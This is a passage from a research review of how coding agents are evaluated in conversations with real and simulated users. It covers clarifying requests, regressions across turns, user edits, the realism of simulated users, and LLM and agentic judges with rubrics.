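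The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would count as silent. The summaries also left out more error messages and code than real vague issues tend to. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares each trajectory with a list of facts the agent should establish before it writes code. Agents covered the purpose and scope of a request best. Codex covered only about 42% of the points on code structure and the same share of those on the meaning of the data. On the date bug, an agent might know that the customer wants correct dates but not check whether the stored times are universal or local.

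*RealSWE* (2026) recommends that users state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a feature. An agent could also ask for these details when they are missing. The experiments behind this recommendation did not include the strongest models.

### Does earlier work survive the next request?

In a conversation, an agent can solve a task and then break its own solution in a later turn. Brehme gives an example from a pilot of SWE-DIVE, in which the agent had to fix how Astropy analyses nested models. Its first reply was a one-line change of the same kind as the reference patch. The simulated user, playing the vague requester, asked whether the change covered every combination of models. In response, the agent rewrote the surrounding functions and broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before.

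The pilot covered 11 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coding agent:

| Form of the task | Tasks solved | Tasks with a newly broken test |
|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 3 | 2 |
| Expert nitpicker | 4 | 5 |
| Mind changer | 4 | 4 |
| Vague requester | 3 | 5 |

With one run per task, a difference of one or two tasks means little. The conversations did change which tasks the agent solved. The agent fixed one bug in the Requests library with all three simulated users but not from the complete request, and it fixed one Django bug only from the complete request. Brehme notes that splitting a task into parts may make it easier. The simulated user also has the reference solution, and in the Astropy task the expert nitpicker dictated an exact line of code.

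*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a larger test, also found broken requirements. Agents implemented a newly requested behaviour on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but some of those responses left earlier requirements unfinished. Of the stages that failed their checks and received corrective feedback, only 15.4% became fully correct within two revisions. Even a successful repair of one requirement left another unmet in 20.9% of cases. An evaluator who checks only the latest request would miss these failures.

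*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the conversation to 100 change requests. The agent first builds a small web server, then receives requests to add, rename or remove parts of it, with five changes in each request. Software generates the tests without a language model, but in the main experiments a language model chooses the changes from a fixed list of types. The written instructions contain everything the agent needs to pass the tests. The run ends the first time the agent still fails a turn's tests after any permitted retries.

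Long conversations magnify differences that a short test can hardly detect. Without retries, the best of seven open-weight models lasted 6.2 turns on average. If the chance of success were the same on every turn, it would be about 86%, which sounds respectable for a single request. Even at 99% per turn, an agent would average only 63 turns and finish the whole sequence about 36% of the time. The 6.2-turn average comes from 20 scenarios and one type of program, and the models tested are behind today's best.

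Work on a real project continues after the first failure, so errors can accumulate. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures how an agent's changes affect the agents that work on the code afterwards. Most of the added difficulty came from failing tests that later agents inherited and almost never repaired. When the earlier code passed its tests, the study detected no added difficulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests similar sequences of changes on real projects, with 20 consecutive requests from each of 280 stretches of development history. Each request starts a new conversation on the code left by the previous one.

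### When the user changes the code

Users also edit files themselves. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found user edits in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. To test how agents cope, they wrote small, plausible edits that conflict with the task. For the date bug, such an edit might add a third time conversion. Each edit had to make the reference patch fail when the two were combined, so the agent could not succeed by ignoring the edit. The simulated user applied the edit up to three times, when the agent reached the relevant code, and sent a message about it.

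Across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate fell by 7.7 points. The losses varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and stayed first, while MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7% and dropped from third to eighth. Qwen 3.7 Max started slightly behind MiniMax M2.7 and finished almost eight points ahead. Each figure is an average of three runs, and MiniMax's loss is several times the variation between runs.

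The drop came mostly from the conflict in the code, since interruption alone did little harm. In two controls, messages without edits changed scores by between −2 and +3 points in the four models tested, and small helpful edits lowered the average of seven models by only 0.1 points. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced the code with a wrong fix of its own.

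These edits are deliberately wrong, so the 7.7-point drop is not an estimate of how much ordinary users lower an agent's score. Current models also struggle with other changes during a task. *SWE-Shift* (2026) includes tasks in which a constraint becomes visible only after work has begun. Thirteen of the 17 systems tested scored zero on these tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 16.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 14.9%.

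### Is a late success a sign of skill?

A higher score after eight turns in UserSWE is not by itself evidence of greater skill, because an agent has more information on later turns than it had on the first. The scores by turn are also cumulative, so they cannot fall, and a session ends as soon as the tests pass, so no later request can lead the agent to undo its work.

In one UserSWE session, passing the tests depended on a name the user didn't mention until the third turn. The user first complained that a generated date could not be saved in a common data format and suggested an option that returns text, which the agent added. The user then asked to choose the text's format, and the agent allowed that too. The tests still failed because they required an argument named `pattern`. Once the user mentioned that name, the agent added the argument and every test passed. The session scored 0.6,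 although the agent's first two replies had done what the user asked.

Sobal and colleagues separated the effect of extra attempts from the effect of extra information. In the OpenCode harness, the model GLM-5 lasted 4.5 turns with no retries. With two retries per turn and feedback saying only that the tests had failed, it lasted 10.7 turns. When the feedback also described each failure, it lasted 57. A developer who can only say "it's still broken" should expect a result closer to 10.7 turns.

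The objection is weaker for comparisons between agents on the same task. UserSWE makes the same pool of information available to all of them, and using hints well is one of the skills a coding agent needs. But an agent that fails early receives more of that information than one that succeeds early, which narrows the gap between their final scores. The discounted rate counteracts this by applying a penalty for each turn, the size of which Wu and colleagues chose.

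The effect of a conversation also depends on what it replaces. More turns add information to a vague opening request, but when a conversation replaces a complete issue, the agent has to obtain information it would otherwise have been given. Every model in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment did worse in conversation than with the complete issue. An agent whose score drops only a little between the two is good at finding out what the user wants, whatever its overall score.

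SWE-Touch largely avoids the objection, because the agent has the full issue from the start and the user's edits make the task harder. Its changes in rank are therefore the best evidence here that working with a user takes abilities that single-request scores don't measure. Those scores still carry a lot of information, since the two best models and the worst kept their ranks. They are least reliable for choosing among agents of similar strength, because agents a few points apart on a single-request test can differ much more in how they handle a user.

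Two extra runs of UserSWE would show how much of the late improvement comes from the hints. One would give the agent the whole information pool at the start, and the other would allow the same number of attempts with no new information.

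## Do simulated users behave like real developers?

The conversations in the previous section are informative only if the simulated users are realistic. There are three ways to judge this: whether people who read the conversation can tell the simulated user from a person, whether it replies as one particular developer did, and whether the agents that do best with it also do best with real developers.

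A simulated user can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the agent, while working on the date bug, renames a column that the developer wanted left alone, and the simulated user writes, "ok but evening invoices still look off." The message sounds human, but the real developer would have complained about the column. A simulated user that objects to the renaming in stiff, over-polite sentences sounds less human but may still rank agents as the developer would. A benchmark that compares agents mainly needs the right ranking, which is also the hardest of the three standards to check.

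### Can people tell the difference?

Wu and colleagues at Meta tested whether the simulated user in SWE-Together looks human. Four annotators read pairs of conversations on the same task, one with the original developer and one with the simulated user, and chose which one they thought had the real developer. The 156 pairs covered 52 tasks and three coding agents. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real developer in 46% of the 312 judgments.

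Annotators who guessed would mistake the simulated user for the real developer 50% of the time, and annotators who always recognised the real developer would do so 0% of the time. The actual rate was 46%, so they were right slightly more often than chance. The 95% interval runs from 40.5% to 51.6%. It includes 50%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. But it also includes 41%, at which they would have been right 59% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval is about as wide as it would be for 312 independent judgments, but three pairs share each real session. The simulated user is clearly not a crude fake, but the study is too small to show that it passes for human.

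The annotators also could not know what this developer would have said to a different agent. A plausible message can still come too early or miss a mistake the developer would have noticed, and a simulated user that accepts nearly everything can look like an easygoing person.

Kim and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-6 Luna, much the same question and got a very different answer. They measured how far the model's accuracy was from chance, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 50 means always telling simulated users from real ones. For SWE-Together's simulated user, the distance was 26.3 on single replies and 47.8 on whole sessions. SWE-WhatIf's own simulated user was harder to detect, at 19.7 and 24.7. Unlike the human study, these sessions involved an agent instructed to repeat the mistakes in the recording. Even so, whether a simulated user seems human evidently depends a good deal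 on whether the judge is a person or a language model.

Developers can judge imitations of themselves better than strangers can. Kim and colleagues recruited 16 users of coding agents and built a simulated version of each from one of that person's recorded sessions. The participants recognised themselves fully in 49% of the simulated replies and partly in another 38%, and found the remaining 13% unlike them. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy. Three complained that theirs kept insisting on something they would have dropped, such as a live test the agent had already said it could not run.

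### Replying as the recorded user did

To measure this second kind of realism, Kim and colleagues stopped 89 recorded sessions at each developer reply, 569 in total, and had four simulators write the next message. A judge model rated how closely each message matched the real one in content and style, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. They also had the simulators write three replies in a row, and repeated both tests on sessions with paraphrased messages and some merged turns.

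| Simulator | Next reply | Three replies in a row | Rewritten sessions, average | Adaptation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of goals | 26.3 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 55.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT | 35.0 | 31.4 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 66.3% |

The best score for a single reply is 53.2, just above the middle of the scale. That is modest given that SWE-WhatIf and SWE-Together both build each simulated user from the same session it then has to reproduce. SWE-Together's prompt even contains the developer's later messages word for word. SWE-WhatIf's small lead over SWE-Together on single replies comes mostly from style (57.0 against 53.7), and the two are almost level on content (49.5 against 49.0).

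Matching a recording is weak evidence of how a simulated user would respond to an agent that does something new, and in that case there is no real reply to compare with. The adaptation test, in the last column, addresses this by using the actions the developer had objected to. For each session, Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. For example, if the developer had complained that the agent committed every change without asking, the first agent would always commit everything and the second would ask which changes to commit. A faithful simulated user should find less to complain about in the second agent, so that agent should get the better score.

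The score has to reflect effort as well as results. If $s$ is the percentage of the session's goals that the agent met, and $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request, then

$$\text{burden-adjusted score} = s \times \frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}.$$

Suppose the real developer sent five follow-up messages and the agent meets 80% of the goals. If the simulated user sent three messages, the score is 80 × 6/4 = 120. If it sent seven, the score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. Every message counts, including new requests. SWE-Together's User Correction, by contrast, counts only complaints and doubts. A simulated user that asks for unnecessary work therefore lowers the agent's score, and one that stays silent may raise it.

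The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the careful agent scored higher, with ties counting as half. A simulator that cannot distinguish the two agents would give a win rate of 50%. With SWE-WhatIf, the careful agent scored higher on 52 tasks, lower on 23 and the same on 14, a statistically significant difference. With the other three simulators, the win rates were not significantly different from 50%.

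SWE-Together's simulated user reproduces recorded replies almost as well as SWE-WhatIf's, but its replies hardly depend on whether a new agent repeats the original agent's mistakes. The test somewhat favours SWE-WhatIf, which turns a developer's objections into explicit criteria, because it covers only mistakes that the developer objected to. SWE-WhatIf's 66.3% also leaves many tasks on which the careful agent gained nothing, though some of those may be due to the agents rather than the simulated user.

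The errors that Kim and colleagues counted in these replays help explain the win rates. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels agreed fairly well with one researcher's on a sample of 100 replays (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For each kind of error, the table gives the share of each simulator's 178 replays that contain it.

| Error by the simulated user | Plain list of goals | SWE-INTERACT | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
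|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature: asks for something before the real user did | 77.5% | 53.4% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Extra: asks for work the real user never wanted | 64.0% | 70.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Passive: lets the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 1.7% | 3.4% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| Omitted: leaves out a request that still applies | 18.5% | 23.6% | 35.4% | 21.3% |

These errors can raise or lower an agent's score. A premature request gives the agent information that it should have had to ask for or work without. Passive approval leaves a mistake in the code but saves a message. If the simulated user omits a requirement, the agent may fail for not meeting it. Two simulators with similar overall error rates can therefore favour different agents.

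### What happens when the user is always clear and correct?

Benchmark designers can avoid some of these errors by making the simulated user state every problem precisely and suggest the right cause. Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested how this affects scores in UserSWE. In the real sessions behind the benchmark, 19% of users opened this way, but only 0.72% of sessions stayed clear and correct for five consecutive turns on the same issue. Many sessions were too short to qualify, and among those that lasted five turns, the share was 2.81%.

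Four agents each attempted the 50 single-bug tasks twice, once with a user who was always clear and correct and once with the mix of personas measured in the real sessions. The scores are discounted pass rates, which are higher when an agent succeeds in fewer turns.

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Measured mix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
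| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Three of the four agents did worse with the more realistic mix. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6-Astra grew from 0.032 to 0.088. With 50 tasks, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

A second analysis, covering all 72 tasks, suggests larger effects but is less reliable than the controlled comparison. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash ranks seventh of eleven agents on the 55 tasks where the user's opening message is clear and first on the 17 where it is vague. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek handles vague users especially well, because the vague group is small, the two groups contain different tasks, and in the controlled comparison DeepSeek did worse with the mix of users that includes vague ones. The controlled comparison suggests that an ideal user makes the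 benchmark a little easier for most agents.

Each persona occurs at a realistic rate in the measured mix. But no real developers worked on these tasks with the agents, so the experiment can't show which set of scores is closer to what developers would get.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

Two studies made that kind of comparison directly, but for customer service instead of coding. Both had people play the customers in τ-bench.

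Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the agent five times on each candidate task with a simulated user, then took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. The agent's average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%.

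With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is close to its overall rate with simulated users because much larger errors on individual tasks partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the people on tasks it had never solved with a simulated user, but with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved 60% of the time with one. The average absolute gap across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

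Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that failed all five times may have done so just by chance, so its success rate should rise when anyone tries it again. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, that drop could easily be due to chance.

The result also depended on who the users were. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated user could match both groups. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively.

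Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the user was usually responsible. Engineers who study only simulated failures would see many mistakes in the agent's actions but too few of the misunderstandings that real people introduce.

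In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people in the United States completed all 165 τ-bench tasks, three times over, with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and 31 language models acted as simulated users with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The simulated users gave away more information at the start and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. Of the people's messages, 29% were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

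Zhou and colleagues score simulated users on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages four scores for behaviour in the conversation, one for how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's, and one for how closely the agent's success rates with the simulated user match those with people. Groups of people compared with one another score 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7.

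The separate parts of the index are more useful here than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest totals of any general-purpose model, at 60.3, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of only 8.1 points across difficulty levels, no more than one group of people differed from another. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, at 73.5, but its success rates were off by 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was the smallest among 31 simulators, so luck probably played some part, but these results suggest that a more human manner does not guarantee more accurate scores.

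Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to make a simulated user more human by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for real people, and the average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Making the simulated user more difficult is no safer, since agents did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' poor grasp of their instructions.

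Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this applies to coding. Their participants were playing customers from a script, whereas developers know their own projects and can inspect the agent's work. UserSWE's comparison is consistent with the customer-service results, since most agents did better with an idealised user. Both customer-service studies also paired people with only one agent. They show that simulated users can give the wrong success rate, but not whether they rank agents wrongly, since adding ten points to every agent's success rate would leave the order unchanged.

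### Do they rank coding agents as real users do?

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing whether simulated users behave like real developers. They replayed 58 recorded sessions with five models and compared the resulting ranking of the models with the one on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with coding agents.

| Model | SWE-WhatIf score | Goals met | Rank in SWE-WhatIf | Rank in SWE-Together | Rank in Agent Arena |
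|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 65.3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 65.1% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 61.9% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 57.9% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 58.7% | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Five models form ten pairs. SWE-WhatIf ranks nine of them in the same order as Agent Arena, and SWE-Together ranks eight. Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total, is 0.80 for SWE-WhatIf and 0.60 for SWE-Together. DeepSWE, which has no simulated user, scores 0.53 after an adjustment for a tie. SWE-WhatIf's advantage over SWE-Together is only one pair of models. A random order of five models would reach 0.80 or more about 4% of the time, so the agreement is encouraging but rests on very little data. The rankings also used different harnesses and reasoning settings.

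SWE-WhatIf ranks the models in the same order as Agent Arena except for GPT-6 Luna and Kimi K3, which it reverses because it adjusts for the number of messages. Ranking the models only by the share of goals they met would match Agent Arena's whole ranking. The differences are too small to count against the adjustment, but they provide no evidence that it brings the ranking closer to real users' experience.

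A single ranking may also hide differences between users. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 35 tasks in which no request depended on something that happened during the session, such as a failing test, but fourth on the other 23. It also ranked first with detailed opening requests and third with brief ones. Developers who plan everything in advance might reasonably choose a different model from those who work things out along the way.

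In the user study, each of the 16 participants predicted how three agents would rank, then read replays of part of their own session without knowing which agent was which. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking, including 10 who changed their first choice. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for the session.

The replays changed people's minds, but the study did not test whether the new rankings were right. The participants never used the agents on these tasks. Each replay had at most three turns, and the agents had no network access or installed packages, which may have hidden the advantages of the larger models. A follow-up could have the participants use all three agents on their next few tasks and then check whether they still agreed with their rankings.

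Richards and Wessel (2025), in *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants*, had already called for repeated comparisons between simulated users and small studies with real ones. Zhou and colleagues propose an affordable way to do this. They suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. For coding, these people would ideally be developers who each work with several agents in repositories they know.

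## How does a language model grade a coding agent's work?

Tests can check only part of a coding agent's work, whether the requests come from a real developer or a simulated one. Suppose the developer with the date bug asks halfway through the session for a new test with an evening invoice, and at the end for a short explanation of what went wrong. Tests written before the session may not cover the first request, and no test can assess the explanation. Wu and colleagues at Meta gave SWE-Together an LLM judge for reasons like these, and because fixed tests can reject a solution that differs from the original developer's. They add that reading the changed lines isn't enough, because the evidence may be in a configuration file, in code that calls the changed function, or in a command's output.

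*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering. In its description, a judge receives the work, the criteria and sometimes a reference solution. The judge then scores one piece of work, compares two or ranks several, and may explain its verdict. Coding benchmarks mostly score one patch at a time, and their judges differ mainly in how much evidence they can examine.

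### Reading the request and the patch

The simplest judge reads the request and the patch and estimates whether the patch is correct. It needs no tests or sandbox. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, measured how useful this judge's verdicts are. They had two models write 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, had different graders each choose one patch per task, and ran the hidden tests on the chosen patches.

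| How the patch was chosen | Solved, Qwen3-32B | Solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that a model wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge with the request and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a judge with a rubric based on the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the hidden tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, the simple judge achieved about half of the possible improvement over choosing at random. It did slightly better than model-written tests, which have to run in the sandbox and also distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

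This judge avoids one cause of false rejection because it doesn't need the agent's function to have a particular name, but it has to predict what the code will do. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of security fixes, compares judges that only read patches with tests that run the original attack on the patched program. The two agreed about 80% of the time. The judges missed compilation and runtime errors, and sometimes rejected a valid fix because it looked different from the reference patch.

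A judge can also report a failure that didn't happen. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. In five cases, it cited compilation errors in code that had already run. Many of the rejections may still be right, since a patch can pass such a test without fixing the cause of the bug. The judge gave this reason for 26.6% of the rejections.

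### Writing a rubric from the repository

The best judge in the table above scores each patch against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). An agent explores the repository and writes the rubric before it sees any patch. For the date bug, an essential criterion might be that the export applies the customer's time zone exactly once. A second model, which has no tools, then marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

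Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted this method for companies that want to compare agents on their own code, where tests may be missing or hard to run. Writing a rubric cost a median of $0.25, and scoring a patch cost half a cent. They checked the scores against the hidden tests on 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. When one patch for a task passed the tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing.

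A rubric is more useful to a developer than a verdict alone because it shows which requirement a patch missed. It also adds a second source of error. Gerek and colleagues distinguish errors in the rubric's criteria from errors the judge makes in applying sound criteria. They told the rubric writer to write criteria that would accept any correct implementation, but among patches that passed the tests, those resembling the reference patch still scored higher.

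Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5, which had the reference patch and the tests, classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were mostly too specific, redundant or in conflict with the task. A patch that passes the tests but scores low on the rubric is therefore well worth reading, though the score is only weak evidence that the patch is wrong.

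### Fixing the goals before seeing any candidate

SWE-Together combines a rubric with a judge that can inspect the repository. In the first phase, a model writes a weighted list of goals for each task. It may look at the reference patch to learn what the original solution did, but the goals describe behaviour and don't prescribe a particular implementation. The list is then final. In the second phase, the judge examines each agent's repository together with the test results, decides whether the code meets each goal, and cites its evidence. Ordinary software checks that the judge has covered every goal and adds up the score:

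$$\text{score} = \sum_g w_g m_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1,$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of goal $g$, and $m_g$ is 1 if the code meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. As before, 0.85 is the threshold for success.

Suppose the date bug has three goals: every exported date is right (weight 0.5), the project has a test with an evening invoice (0.3), and the agent has explained the cause to the user (0.2). A patch that meets only the first two scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 and fails. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same patch would score 0.90 and pass.

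Fixing the goals in advance prevents the judge from changing its standard to suit each solution, for example by not penalizing a missing test because the rest of the patch looks good. However, a mistake in the list of goals affects the grade of every agent that attempts the task.

Of the 93 usable reference patches, 73 passed (the 78% mentioned earlier) and 57 scored a perfect 1.0. About 35% of the goals they missed concern the process, such as finding the cause before editing or answering a follow-up question. No submission can meet these goals, because the judge scores only the final repository.

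Some other reference patches were incomplete because the original work spanned several commits or sessions. A few of the developers' own solutions were also flawed. In one session, the developer fixed several parts of the program but left the main bug. The 78% is therefore useful for comparison with agents graded under the same rubric, but it is not an estimate of how often the developers' work was correct.

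### Letting the judge look for evidence

An *agentic judge*, which can open files, run code or inspect the trajectory, decides for itself what to check. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, express the difference formally. An ordinary judge computes its verdict $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$ from the work $x$ and a fixed context $C$. An agentic judge goes through a series of steps:

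$$q_t \sim \pi(k_t), \qquad r_t = \text{result of } q_t, \qquad k_{t+1} = \text{update}(k_t, q_t, r_t), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{verdict}(k_T).$$

At step $t$, the judge's policy $\pi$ uses the information collected so far, $k_t$, to choose a check $q_t$. The judge adds the result, $r_t$, to this information and bases its verdict on the final collection, $k_T$. For the patch that adds a day to every date, the judge could export the 20:00 invoice, which would show 15 March instead of 14 March. A judge that only reads the patch would have to work out that result from the code.

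Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, ran an early test of this approach. Their benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks in building AI software, such as training a classifier and saving a chart of its results, with 365 requirements in total. Three coding agents built on GPT-4o attempted the tasks. Three people independently judged whether each agent had met each requirement, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The table shows how often each judge agreed with that consensus.

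| Agent being judged | Ordinary LLM judge | Agentic judge | One person, on average | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 94.0% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

The ordinary judge's rate of agreement with the consensus overstates how well it judged, because most requirements were not met. A judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the consensus 57% of the time for OpenHands, which met 43% of the requirements, and 78% of the time for MetaGPT, which met 22%. The agentic judge did about as well as one person, but not as well as three people voting.

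Much of the gain came from finding the right files. On OpenHands, agreement rose from 65% with no tools to 76% when the judge had a map of the project, 82% when it could read files and 90% when it could locate the files relevant to a requirement. None of the judge's tools ran the submitted program. Zhuge and colleagues also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but this made it less accurate because one wrong verdict led to others, which is a risk of judging in steps.

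The agentic judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours. The human judges needed 86.5 hours, which would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour, a low wage for experts. The ordinary judge cost $29.63, almost as much as the agentic one, but finished in 11 minutes.

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRDBench, a benchmark that gives the judge commands to run. Its 50 projects have 1,258 criteria: 408 unit tests, 732 command-line sessions with prepared input, and 118 comparisons of output files. The judge runs each command, compares the result with the expected one, and gives 2 points for a match, 1 if the program runs but the result is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't run.

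Fu and colleagues also trained a judge. A large model produced 2,147 examples of judging. The researchers kept the 1,742 whose score matched that of human annotators, removed those that were too long or misused the tools, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on the remaining 911. They tested it on agents whose work was not in the training data. It gave the same score as the annotators on 92.7% of criteria, compared with 55.5% before training. Three other general-purpose models reached 87% to 88%, and human annotators reached 95.8%.

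This agreement is only partly comparable with the DevAI results, because about a third of the criteria are unit tests, for which the judge mainly has to read the outcome correctly. Supplying the commands also brings back a cause of false rejection, since the agent's program must have the interface that the commands expect. When Fu and colleagues let agents design their own interfaces and asked the judge to adapt the tests, the differences between agents' scores shrank. The researchers could no longer tell whether the agent's code or the judge's adaptation had caused a failure, and they recommend keeping the interface fixed.

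### Running the tests first, then asking two models

UserSWE also adapts tests, but under stricter conditions. After the hidden tests run at the end of a turn, one model, the Judge, writes the user's next message and a verdict with supporting evidence. A model from another company, the Reviewer, can rewrite any of this before it takes effect. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 swap the two roles between tasks because models tend to favour output from their own family. A passing test overrides a failing verdict from the Judge, so the models mainly affect cases where a test fails but the code may still be right.

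The Reviewer rewrote the Judge's output on 40.9% of turns, 62.4% when GPT-5.6-Sol was the Reviewer and 25.4% when Claude Opus 5 was. Each model reviewed only the other's work, so GPT-5.6-Sol may be a stricter reviewer, or Claude Opus 5 may make more mistakes as a judge. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's objections, 70% were to claims that the test results didn't support. Claude Opus 5 objected about equally often to such claims and to messages that broke the rules for the simulated user.

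These rates don't measure how often the verdict was wrong, because the Reviewer could also object to the evidence behind a correct verdict. In one session, the Judge correctly decided that the work was unfinished but reported that the test command had ended without an error and cited an import failure that was not in the results. The Reviewer corrected the evidence and kept the verdict. Wu and colleagues at Tencent report that 87.4% of objections were rated major or critical, meaning that they could have affected the score, the decision to continue or the next message.

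A second model can catch a claim that the first one made up, but grading this way is expensive. Judging and reviewing the work of DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash cost roughly 100 yuan per task, compared with 4.3 yuan for the agent's own work.

The adapted tests produce what Wu and colleagues call an *equivalent pass*. One hidden test called the function `estimate_battery_level_percentage` with a voltage of 3811 and expected the answer 50. The agent had written a function that gave the right answer but named it `voltage_to_percent`, so the test failed. The Judge can then propose a rewritten test, which has to meet four conditions:

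1. The rewritten test passes on the agent's code.
2. The tests of existing behaviour still pass.
3. The rewritten test fails on the old code, from before the agent's changes.
4. The Reviewer agrees that it still checks the behaviour the task requires.

The third condition excludes tests so weak that they pass without any fix. In the battery example, the rewritten test met all four conditions. It identified the function by its single argument and kept all 22 pairs of voltage and percentage. But any test of a new function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. Meeting the third condition is then little evidence that the test is strong, and the result depends on how much of the original test the rewrite keeps.

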